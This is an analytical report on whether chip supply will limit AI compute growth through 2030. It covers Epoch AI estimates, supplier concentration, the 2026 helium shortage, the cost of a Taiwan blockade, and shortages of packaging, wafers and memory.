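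It is harder to tell whether training runs are still on the trend. The largest run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of fourfold a year from there would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. But AI companies publish little about their newest models, so larger runs may already have taken place.

Data centres, at least, are growing quickly enough. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, faster than the growth in chip sales.

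Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that chip production could allow training runs of 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, while the existing trend requires 10,000 times. Chip production is therefore unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. Financing does not look like the immediate obstacle either, judging by Anthropic's expansion, which Epoch AI uses as the test case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

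The forecast by Bengio and colleagues is probably not independent of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. For both figures, they cite a study that gives the same 10 to 40% range for one company's share as Epoch AI did, and their figure for the trend is also the same. Training runs that grow fourfold a year would use up the tenfold margin in only about 20 months, so if the estimate is right, chips could become the limit around 2032 unless supply increases further.

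### How far a larger share can go

The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

largest run = world's chips × one company's share × share of its chips used in the run × operations per chip during the run

A company can therefore train a much larger model without waiting for an equal increase in the world's chips. Leading developers currently have plenty of room to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. The rest was used for things such as choosing social media posts and advertisements or running smaller companies' models.

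OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two leading companies start with 20% of the total and grow at OpenAI's pace while the total keeps tripling, their share rises by a third each year. The middle column of the table follows this example from Epoch AI. The last column assumes the world's total grows more slowly, matching the recent growth in chip sales.

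| Years from the start | Share if the world's total grows 3 times a year | Share if it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible (over 100%) |
| 5 | 84% | impossible (over 100%) |

The two companies could grow faster than the industry for more than five years in the first case but for less than three and a half in the second. Slower chip production therefore reduces the total supply and also shortens the time they can grow by taking a larger share. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and others want to keep their own chips.

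After that, the leading companies' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks the industry could do this only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, partly because researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

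A company can also give its largest run a bigger share of its own chips. Suppose it owns 10% of the world's chips and uses a tenth of them for the run, or 1% of the total. If it later owns 40% and uses 80% of those, the run gets 32% of the total and can be 32 times as large, even if no one makes more chips. That equals two and a half years of growth at fourfold a year. But the company can do this only once, and no more than two companies could own 40% each.

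A company that used 80% of its chips for training, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, could lose a lot of business. It would have fewer chips left to serve users, whose payments help to buy the next chips. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's estimates in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues believe it would have risen more if the company had had more compute.

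For this reason, the share argument is stronger for AI's abilities than for the amount of work AI does, which depends on the chips left for inference. Moving chips from social media feeds to AI agents lets AI do more work. Once there are none left to move, AI can take over more work only if chipmakers produce more chips or each task needs less compute.

### Physical limits and the rest of this decade

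In the long run, chip production could grow enormously. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, estimates that it could rise by about five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by about 3,000 times. Together these give

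100 × 3,000 = 300,000,

a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add about nine more. These figures cover only the number of chips that the available energy could run. More efficient chips would come on top, with room for about a 200-fold gain from the current type of technology.

The estimate is a strong argument against a permanent ceiling near today's output. It is of very little use for predicting when growth might slow, because Forethought deliberately leaves out human constraints. People would still have to build the fabs, polish the mirrors and raise yields, even with enough solar panels for 300,000 times as many chips. If AI's power use kept multiplying by 2.2 each year, as Europe 2031 estimates it does now, a 300,000-fold increase would still take about 16 years.

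Lead times matter far more than physical limits for chip output in 2030. Wei said in July that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, so a process TSMC began developing today would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033. More money can still speed up work on fabs already planned, and TSMC has moved up production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

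## The case that a few failures could halt AI growth

Analysts who forecast fast growth and those who forecast slow growth both assume that TSMC, ASML and their suppliers will keep working. A third group sees the main danger as a sudden stop at one of these companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that a blockade of Taiwan or the loss of its chip factories "would be an economic apocalypse". Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes classified briefings on this danger that US officials gave chip executives from 2021 on. The executives' companies kept buying most of their chips from Taiwan.

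### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To compute it, square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 10 × 10² = 1,000. The largest maker of high-bandwidth memory has about 57% of the market. If the other two have 22% and 21%, the index is

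57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174,

which matches Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Step or material | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
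| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge processors | 92% (Taiwan) | no figure |
| Blank silicon wafers | 90% (five companies) | no figure |
| Tungsten production | 79% (China) | 6,242 |
| Silicon metal production | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
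| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Taiwan's share is less certain than the table suggests. Akimitsu cites research from 2021 for the 92%, while Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 62%, based on factory capacity in 2024. The two figures probably also rest on different definitions of "most advanced".

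A supplier's outage stops production only if it outlasts customers' stocks and no replacement arrives first, so a high score alone does not make a supplier a single point of failure. ASML has the highest possible score, but if it delivered nothing for a year, the 250 to 300 EUV machines already in fabs would go on printing chips for as long as their spare parts lasted, and the industry would lose growth rather than output. Fabs use up helium every day, so a complete loss of helium would stop them once their stocks ran out, even though several countries produce it.

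A fab's stock of a material lasts much longer when the fab loses only part of its supply. For example, if a fab has a 60-day stock of a gas and loses 30% of its deliveries, it draws only 30% of its daily needs from stock, which lasts 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 days.

The price of a scarce material usually matters little to chipmakers. Akimitsu explains that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip and its price rises tenfold, the chip costs about 0.9% more. Chipmakers can therefore outbid almost any other buyer for the remaining supply, so the danger is that no supply will remain.

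The scores also mix companies with countries. A decision by the Chinese government could remove 99% of the world's gallium supply, but a fire at one Chinese plant would not. This difference matters for every step in the table. After an accident, everyone involved wants production to restart, and rival suppliers gladly take the extra orders. A government that withholds supplies to coerce others wants the stoppage to last and may block the alternatives too.

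### What past shocks did to chip production

The most costly chip shortage so far, in 2021, came mostly from misjudged demand. Carmakers cancelled orders at the start of the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of computers and phones. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Renesas factory in Japan made the shortage worse. The factory took about three months to return to its earlier output. Industry estimates put the loss at roughly 8 to 10 million vehicles that year, and some chips stayed scarce into 2023. Yet worldwide chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021. Carmakers' losses were large because a missing chip worth a few dollars can hold up a whole car, and because they had given up their place in the queue for chips.

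Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Neon prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker reported halting production for lack of it. Prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and chipmakers had responded by building up stocks and finding other suppliers.

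In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where mines supply most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles, the vessels in which wafer makers melt silicon. Both mining companies stopped production, but the larger one, Sibelco, resumed about two weeks later. Companies between the mine and the fab hold stocks of quartz, crucibles and wafers, so such a short interruption was unlikely to affect chip production.

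TSMC also recovered quickly from the magnitude 7.2 earthquake that struck Taiwan in April 2024. More than 70% of its equipment was working again within 10 hours, according to Chen and Lin of the trade publication DIGITIMES. All its fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The power stayed on, and the EUV machines were not damaged. TSMC lost some unfinished wafers and about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance, roughly 0.1% of its revenue that year. It did not change its revenue forecast, as Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* reports.

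However, the recovery is weak evidence of how TSMC would cope with a direct hit, because the epicentre was off the east coast and TSMC's main fabs are in the west. Earthquakes in January 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion, according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war with Iran has tested chipmakers for much longer. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and for most of these uses they have no good substitute. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply until Iranian strikes damaged its Ras Laffan gas complex and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked its exports. In March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the shortage would affect fabs within weeks. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium,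 from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

More than eight months into the helium shortage, fabs appear to be running. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The memory maker SK Hynix said earlier in the year that it had enough stock and several suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, reported that one of its three suppliers was limiting deliveries. This is weak evidence, since chipmakers have reasons to reassure their customers. But TSMC has raised its spending plans since the war began, which would be odd if it expected the shortage to stop its fabs.

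Chipmakers coped partly by changing suppliers. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). *Helium is way more important than you might think* (CBS News) reports that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began.

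Chipmakers also use only about a fifth of the world's helium, according to an estimate in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. The two thirds of supply that remained was more than three times what they needed, so they could keep working as long as they got their helium before other users did. In *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, Small (2026) predicted in March that chipmakers would outbid everyone else. Some of the shortage did fall on other users. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, so the laboratory's staff had to consider which research magnets to give up.

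The shortage could still reach the fabs. Suppliers are drawing down reserves in underground salt caverns, and Russia, another large producer, restricted its exports in April. Repairs in Qatar may take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, and the official in charge said helium could be "a single point of failure", according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*.

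Since 2022, chipmakers have come through shortages because most of the supply survived or the lost supply returned before stocks ran out. They could also pay more than other buyers for what remained. None of this would help much if TSMC's own fabs stopped. Its rivals lack the capacity to replace it, and customers would have to rework their designs before switching. A handful of shocks in six years is also too few to estimate how often a much larger one might occur.

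### What a blockade or war over Taiwan would cost

Bloomberg Economics modelled several possible futures for Taiwan. The table gives the loss of GDP in the first year.

| | War between the US and China | Blockade | Rising tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | no figure |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, more than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic did. Bloomberg Economics considers war and a total blockade unlikely, and it considers rising tensions the most likely of its scenarios. For simplicity, it assumes that the war and the blockade each last a year, although it expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

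The results depend heavily on how factories respond to missing chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factory output falls by the same percentage as chip supply. In a blockade, makers of advanced electronics such as smartphones lose 60% of output and carmakers lose 30%. A war also disrupts production elsewhere in Asia and stops Chinese chip exports, so outside China the losses rise to 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other sectors. Stockpiles would reduce these losses, but the lack of a single irreplaceable Taiwanese chip could stop production of a whole product. If every industry that uses chips shut down, a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP. The model leaves out a ban on Chinese mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares.

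A confidential McKinsey study described by Mickle, which the US chip industry's trade association commissioned in 2022, found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue for industries that need chips, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Revenue at risk differs from lost GDP, so this estimate does not contradict the larger figures. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that a US government working paper estimated a major disruption would raise US logic chip prices by 59%. That figure is of limited use for a total blockade, in which many chips would not be for sale at any price.

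The estimates also differ on how soon the damage would begin. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, while the McKinsey study found that many of the largest US technology companies could operate for several months.

The world's output of AI chips would fall by more than the 62% projected for advanced processors in Bloomberg Economics' model. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced packaging, and even its Arizona fabs depend on Taiwan for this step. Packaging would become the scarcest input, so the drop might be closer to 90%.

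China could also interrupt supply without a formal blockade. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) that China would prefer to take Taiwan without fighting. Drills, inspections and restricted zones might make the route risky enough to drive away shipping companies and their insurers. The same article cites a US intelligence assessment that China's leaders currently have no plan to invade or fixed date for unification. If both are right, a partial or temporary interruption is more likely than the destruction of the fabs.

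### Whether chips protect Taiwan

According to the "silicon shield" argument, Taiwan's importance to the world's chip supply makes war less likely, because China would lose chips that its own factories need and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024) describes the high cost of a war to every side as a reason for some hope. China would also suffer from the loss of shipping, since nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to CSIS figures in The Western Journal. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports that CSIS expects either a blockade or an invasion to impose huge costs on China.

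Chip executives made a similar point to US officials in 2021, asking why Xi Jinping would damage China's economy to take Taiwan. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the executives that the invasion showed countries would seize territory even if it hurt their own economies. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a study by Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund, likewise warns that Xi might attack despite expecting heavy losses, for example if he believed that Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

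A different criticism is that cutting China off from the chips leaves it with less reason to spare TSMC. *TSMC Risk*, an article in the newsletter Stratechery, argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. The article therefore recommends selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC, so that China has something to lose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, strongly opposes such sales and has compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The sales would also strengthen China's AI, so the dispute is partly about whether that is a worse danger than an attack on TSMC.

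Taiwan's chip industry probably helps deter a Chinese attack, since Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the economic damage from a blockade to the loss of semiconductors, but it is very hard to tell how much. China also refrained from invading before TSMC existed, so decades of peace are weak evidence that chips deter it. Deterrence can't prevent an earthquake or an unplanned clash at sea, and it works only as long as China's leaders put the economy first.

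### Limits on minerals and machines

China has already used its control of minerals to restrict exports. It required licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024, after which gallium prices outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year. AI chip production kept growing rapidly throughout, partly because processors are made mainly of silicon. Gallium matters more for other parts of a data centre, such as power electronics and the lasers in optical links.

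A longer ban would also bring in new suppliers. Gallium occurs in the ores of aluminium and zinc, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing mines and refineries could yield five times current production if their owners installed recovery equipment. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when Chinese supplies became cheaper. Companies in several countries have announced recovery projects since 2023. But plants take time to build, and private investors risk heavy losses if China lifts its restrictions and prices collapse.

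Rare earths and tungsten would be harder to replace. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. These go into strong magnets, and the main alternative magnets are about a tenth as strong. Chipmakers use tungsten in the tiny metal contacts that connect transistors to their wiring. Akimitsu identifies rare-earth processing and tungsten as the two mineral supplies that engineers could not work around quickly. A complete and lasting ban on either could do far more harm than the gallium ban did, although China would lose customers and give other countries a reason to build refineries.

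Control over machine exports gives the United States and its allies similar power over China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Such a ban limits what a country can build but does not stop the fabs it already has. Withdrawing spare parts and maintenance would have a faster effect, since complex machines cannot run for long without them.

### What armed forces depend on

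Armed forces need many of the same inputs, so a crisis could leave less for AI. According to CBS News, the Pentagon has asked some defence contractors to quadruple their capacity to make certain weapons during the war with Iran. Cliff Cain, who runs a helium exploration company, told the broadcaster that manufacturers need helium for munitions, fibre optics and the electronics in missiles. Cain has a commercial interest in saying so, but Hindustan Times also lists parts for military drones as at risk from the shortage.

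In 2023 the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* urged the Pentagon to buy chips for critical weapons years in advance, even enough to last a weapon's whole lifetime. It also proposed a 25% tax credit for companies that hold more than 45 days' stock of chips. Both ideas imply that defence supplies are vulnerable to a sudden interruption. If Taiwan's exports stopped, governments would probably give weapons priority. Many weapons use older chips, however, so the military might take helium and other materials from AI companies more than it takes leading-edge fab capacity.

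### What a halt would do to compute

If chip production stopped, AI systems would keep running on the chips already in data centres. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have grown 2.5 times a year, about as fast as recent chip sales. After a year without new chips, the stock would be

1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%

of what people had expected. After two years it would be 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16%.

Some of the old chips would also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and their memory caused roughly half of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. Technicians can fix many faults by restarting or repairing the machine, so the permanent loss should be lower.

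In a partial halt, chipmakers deliver only some fraction f of the chips they had planned. If no chips fail, the stock after n years, as a share of the expected total, is

[1 + f × (2.5ⁿ − 1)] ÷ 2.5ⁿ.

| Case | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips, no failures | 40% | 16% |
| No new chips, 5% of old chips fail each year | 38% | 14% |
| No new chips, 10% fail each year | 36% | 13% |
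| A tenth of planned output, no failures | 46% | 24% |
| Half of planned output, no failures | 70% | 58% |

Failures make little difference over such a short time. How long the halt lasts and whether some production survives matter far more. A rough guess is that a tenth of planned output would survive a blockade of Taiwan, given TSMC's 90% share of packaging.

A one-year halt causes a one-year delay if production then resumes at its old level and growth rate. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because idle fabs would need months before they could export again, according to Bloomberg Economics. Replacing destroyed fabs would take at least the usual three to five years, and TSMC's experienced staff might not be available to run the new ones.

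The loss also depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. If growth had slowed to 1.25 times a year, as Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, a year without new chips would leave total compute at 80% of its expected level. A halt now would therefore put AI much further behind its expected path than a halt after growth had slowed.

AI could keep doing most of the work it already does for people, but taking over more would be much harder. The price of renting chips would rise, and AI companies would probably reserve their chips for the customers who paid most. The leading companies could still train somewhat larger models by taking chips from everyone else.

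### Concentration as a means of control

The same concentration that makes the supply chain fragile also lets governments monitor or restrict AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large groups of chips are easy to detect and count, that their owners can deny access to them, and that only a few companies can make them. Governments could, for example, register each new chip and require AI companies to report large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. Tracking new chips would be much harder if dozens of companies made them,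 so a more resilient supply chain could also be harder to regulate. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls threaten privacy, could concentrate power, and give countries a reason to build their own supply chains.

### Where the three views differ

People who expect a cap on AI growth and people who expect only a delay disagree mainly about how fast suppliers can expand. They disagree about whether ASML and Zeiss can reach 110 EUV machines a year in 2028, and whether investors will pay for enough fabs before they know what AI will earn. They also disagree about how much more existing chips could do with better software and whether AI could speed up chipmaking. The effect on jobs also depends on how much compute each task takes.

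A sudden loss of supply is a concern under either forecast of normal growth. The risk depends on how likely a long stoppage in Taiwan is and whether fabs and packaging plants elsewhere could take over in time. Even a 2% chance of such a stoppage each year would add up to almost 10% over five years. A central forecast for 2030 can leave out a risk of that size, but it still matters to a government or company whose plans depend on AI.

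## What has limited chip output since 2023

Chip output has grown very fast since 2023, while the input in shortest supply has changed almost every year. Forecasts of a cap on AI growth and forecasts of only a delay both have to fit this record, and they differ mainly about 2028 and later.

### How fast output has grown

The best measure of growth is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that newly sold computing power has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers sales mostly from revenue, estimated prices and press reports, then converts the totals into H100-equivalents (*AI Chip Sales*).

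Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. An error that stays the same from year to year changes the totals but not the growth rate, so the growth rate is more reliable than the number of chips. The figures count chips sold, which a data centre may need months to install.

Adding up the sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026 gives these totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

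| Third quarter of | Nvidia and Google | With AMD, Amazon and Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.4 | no data |
| 2024 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

At that time Epoch AI put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It got this figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, which gives a single average rate for the whole period. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth have almost the same average:

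(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The lower figure from October therefore does not mean that growth dropped suddenly in 2026. It mostly leaves out the surge of 2023.

Epoch AI suggests that the further slowdown since 2024, which is not statistically significant, could reflect a lull between two generations of chips, because Nvidia had not reported revenue from Rubin by the quarter that ended in July. The table shows a similar lull before Blackwell, with sales by Nvidia and Google growing 2.6 times in the year before it arrived and 3.1 times in the year after. Growth in Google's chips has not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and about 2.5 times as many as a year earlier.

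Counts of operations also understate how much more chips can do for users. In November, Epoch AI's Jason Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. Li's index of agent capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

Silicon use has grown more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 287,000 CoWoS packaging wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, or 1.8 times as many. If computing power grew 2.5 times, each wafer provided about 1.4 times as much of it, so better chips accounted for a good part of the growth.

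### Packaging first, then power

At the end of 2023, TSMC had enough CoWoS packaging capacity for 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, which was already too little to meet demand for AI chips. Capacity rose to 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used 98% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025 because TSMC added capacity faster than they could use it. The worst of the packaging shortage lasted about two years.

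Electricity and data centres were also a problem over much of the same period. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes power for data centres as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. A packaging shortage could have existed at the same time, since packaging limits how many chips a company can buy and power limits how many it can switch on. The main constraint also differed between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but by early 2026 OpenAI's managers said that their limit had moved from power to chips.

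Shortages of power and chips can worsen each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build less, leaving too few chips when the power arrives. Data centre builders can also respond faster than chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives about two years for building a one-gigawatt data centre and three to five for bringing a fab to full production.

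### What the component study measured

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for about 87% of CoWoS packaging, 90% of HBM memory and 10% of advanced processor wafers (those made at 3 to 5 nanometres) in 2025. This suggests that packaging and memory held back production while processor wafers did not. Epoch AI's component study had first put the shares at over 90% of CoWoS and HBM and about 12% of processor wafers, which supports the same conclusion.

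To estimate demand, the researchers started from the number of chips of each type. They added chips that companies had made but not yet sold, and moved each component back to the time when a factory used it, about 8 to 10 weeks before the sale. They then calculated the wafers needed:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For example, if a wafer has room for 30 chips, 70% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, making a million chips takes about 49,000 wafers.

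The researchers estimated the supply of processor wafers from TSMC's revenue from each node. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 a wafer, that is 400,000 wafers, and the world total is about 445,000 if TSMC has 90% of the capacity. They used analysts' reports for packaging and the memory makers' sales for HBM. Other analysts' figures are close. For example, TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI puts it at 69%.

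A high share does not prove that a component is scarce. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so AI's share of it would be high even if memory makers had plenty to spare. Better evidence of scarcity is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year, and that the four designers' share rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The shares do show where AI companies could still outbid other buyers. Other industries used about nine tenths of the advanced processor wafers, so AI companies could bid for many more of those, but other industries used almost none of the HBM or packaging.

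### The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

That reserve shrank quickly, partly because AI chips moved from the 5-nanometre family of nodes to the 3-nanometre family in 2026. The 10 to 12% combines both families. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together. The processors and networking chips that surround Nvidia's Rubin also moved to 3 nanometres in 2026. Chiam and colleagues count these chips in AI's share of the node, which they put at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

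TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS, and have run near or above 100% since late that year. TSMC gets above 100% by delaying maintenance and, according to Chiam and colleagues, by sending some layers to other fabs. It cannot install more machines without more cleanroom space. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

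Even so, TSMC has raised 3-nanometre output considerably. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 works out at about 133,000 wafers a month, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts capacity in the second quarter of 2026 at 160,000 to 175,000.

TSMC's revenue points the same way. The company earned $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-nanometre chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. If wafers made up about 85% of all revenue, as they did in late 2025, that comes to

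46.7 × 0.85 × 0.33 ≈ $13 billion,

about twice the $6.6 billion of a year earlier. TechNode reported an expected price rise of 15% for the second half of the year. If prices rose by that much, TSMC shipped about 70% more 3-nanometre wafers than a year before. The price is the weakest part of this calculation, but a large increase in output is hard to avoid. Lack of cleanroom space has kept supply below demand without stopping its growth.

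### Taking capacity from phones and other buyers

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers that would have gone to phones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers planned to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If TSMC used a quarter of these for AI chips instead, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. With 5%, it could make about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

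At Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, a quarter of the phone wafers, or about 109,000, would supply 2 GW of AI chips. That is much less than the roughly 36 GW that AI data centres would add in 2026 at their recent growth rate. The chips would also need packaging and memory. At 288 gigabytes each, 0.7 million Rubins would take about 5% of the HBM that Chiam and colleagues expect customers to want in 2026, when there is no spare HBM.

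AI's growing share of the node has a larger effect. A rise from 60% to 86% gives AI about 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC's total output stays the same. After 2027, AI companies can gain little more this way, because a rise from 86% to 100% would give them only 1.16 times as many. TSMC's newer 2-nanometre node, which already brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, will help, but phone makers also want it, and customers have booked its capacity through 2028.

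Nvidia also has to divide its capacity at TSMC among its own products. When uncertainty about export rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China in March 2026, it moved the H200's capacity to the newer Rubin. CNAS concludes from such cases that every AI chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies, and recommends stricter controls and more effort to stop smuggling.

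That rule is too simple to apply to every chip. An H200 uses a 5-nanometre-class processor, so cancelling one does not directly free the 3-nanometre wafer capacity that a Rubin needs. It does free memory and packaging, and TSMC can convert some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. The number of Rubins the United States gains from each H200 it withholds depends on which input is scarcest at the time.

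CNAS also worries about researchers who cannot pay the higher prices. For 2026, Congress approved $30 million for a national programme that gives scientists access to computing power, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion, roughly 23,000 times as much.

### Why memory ran short

The dies in an HBM stack are a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the newest generation, HBM4. The vertical channels and the wide connections to the processor take up space on each die that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, only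 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of stacks work. Nvidia has also asked for faster connections in HBM4, and memory makers struggle to reach those speeds with good yields.

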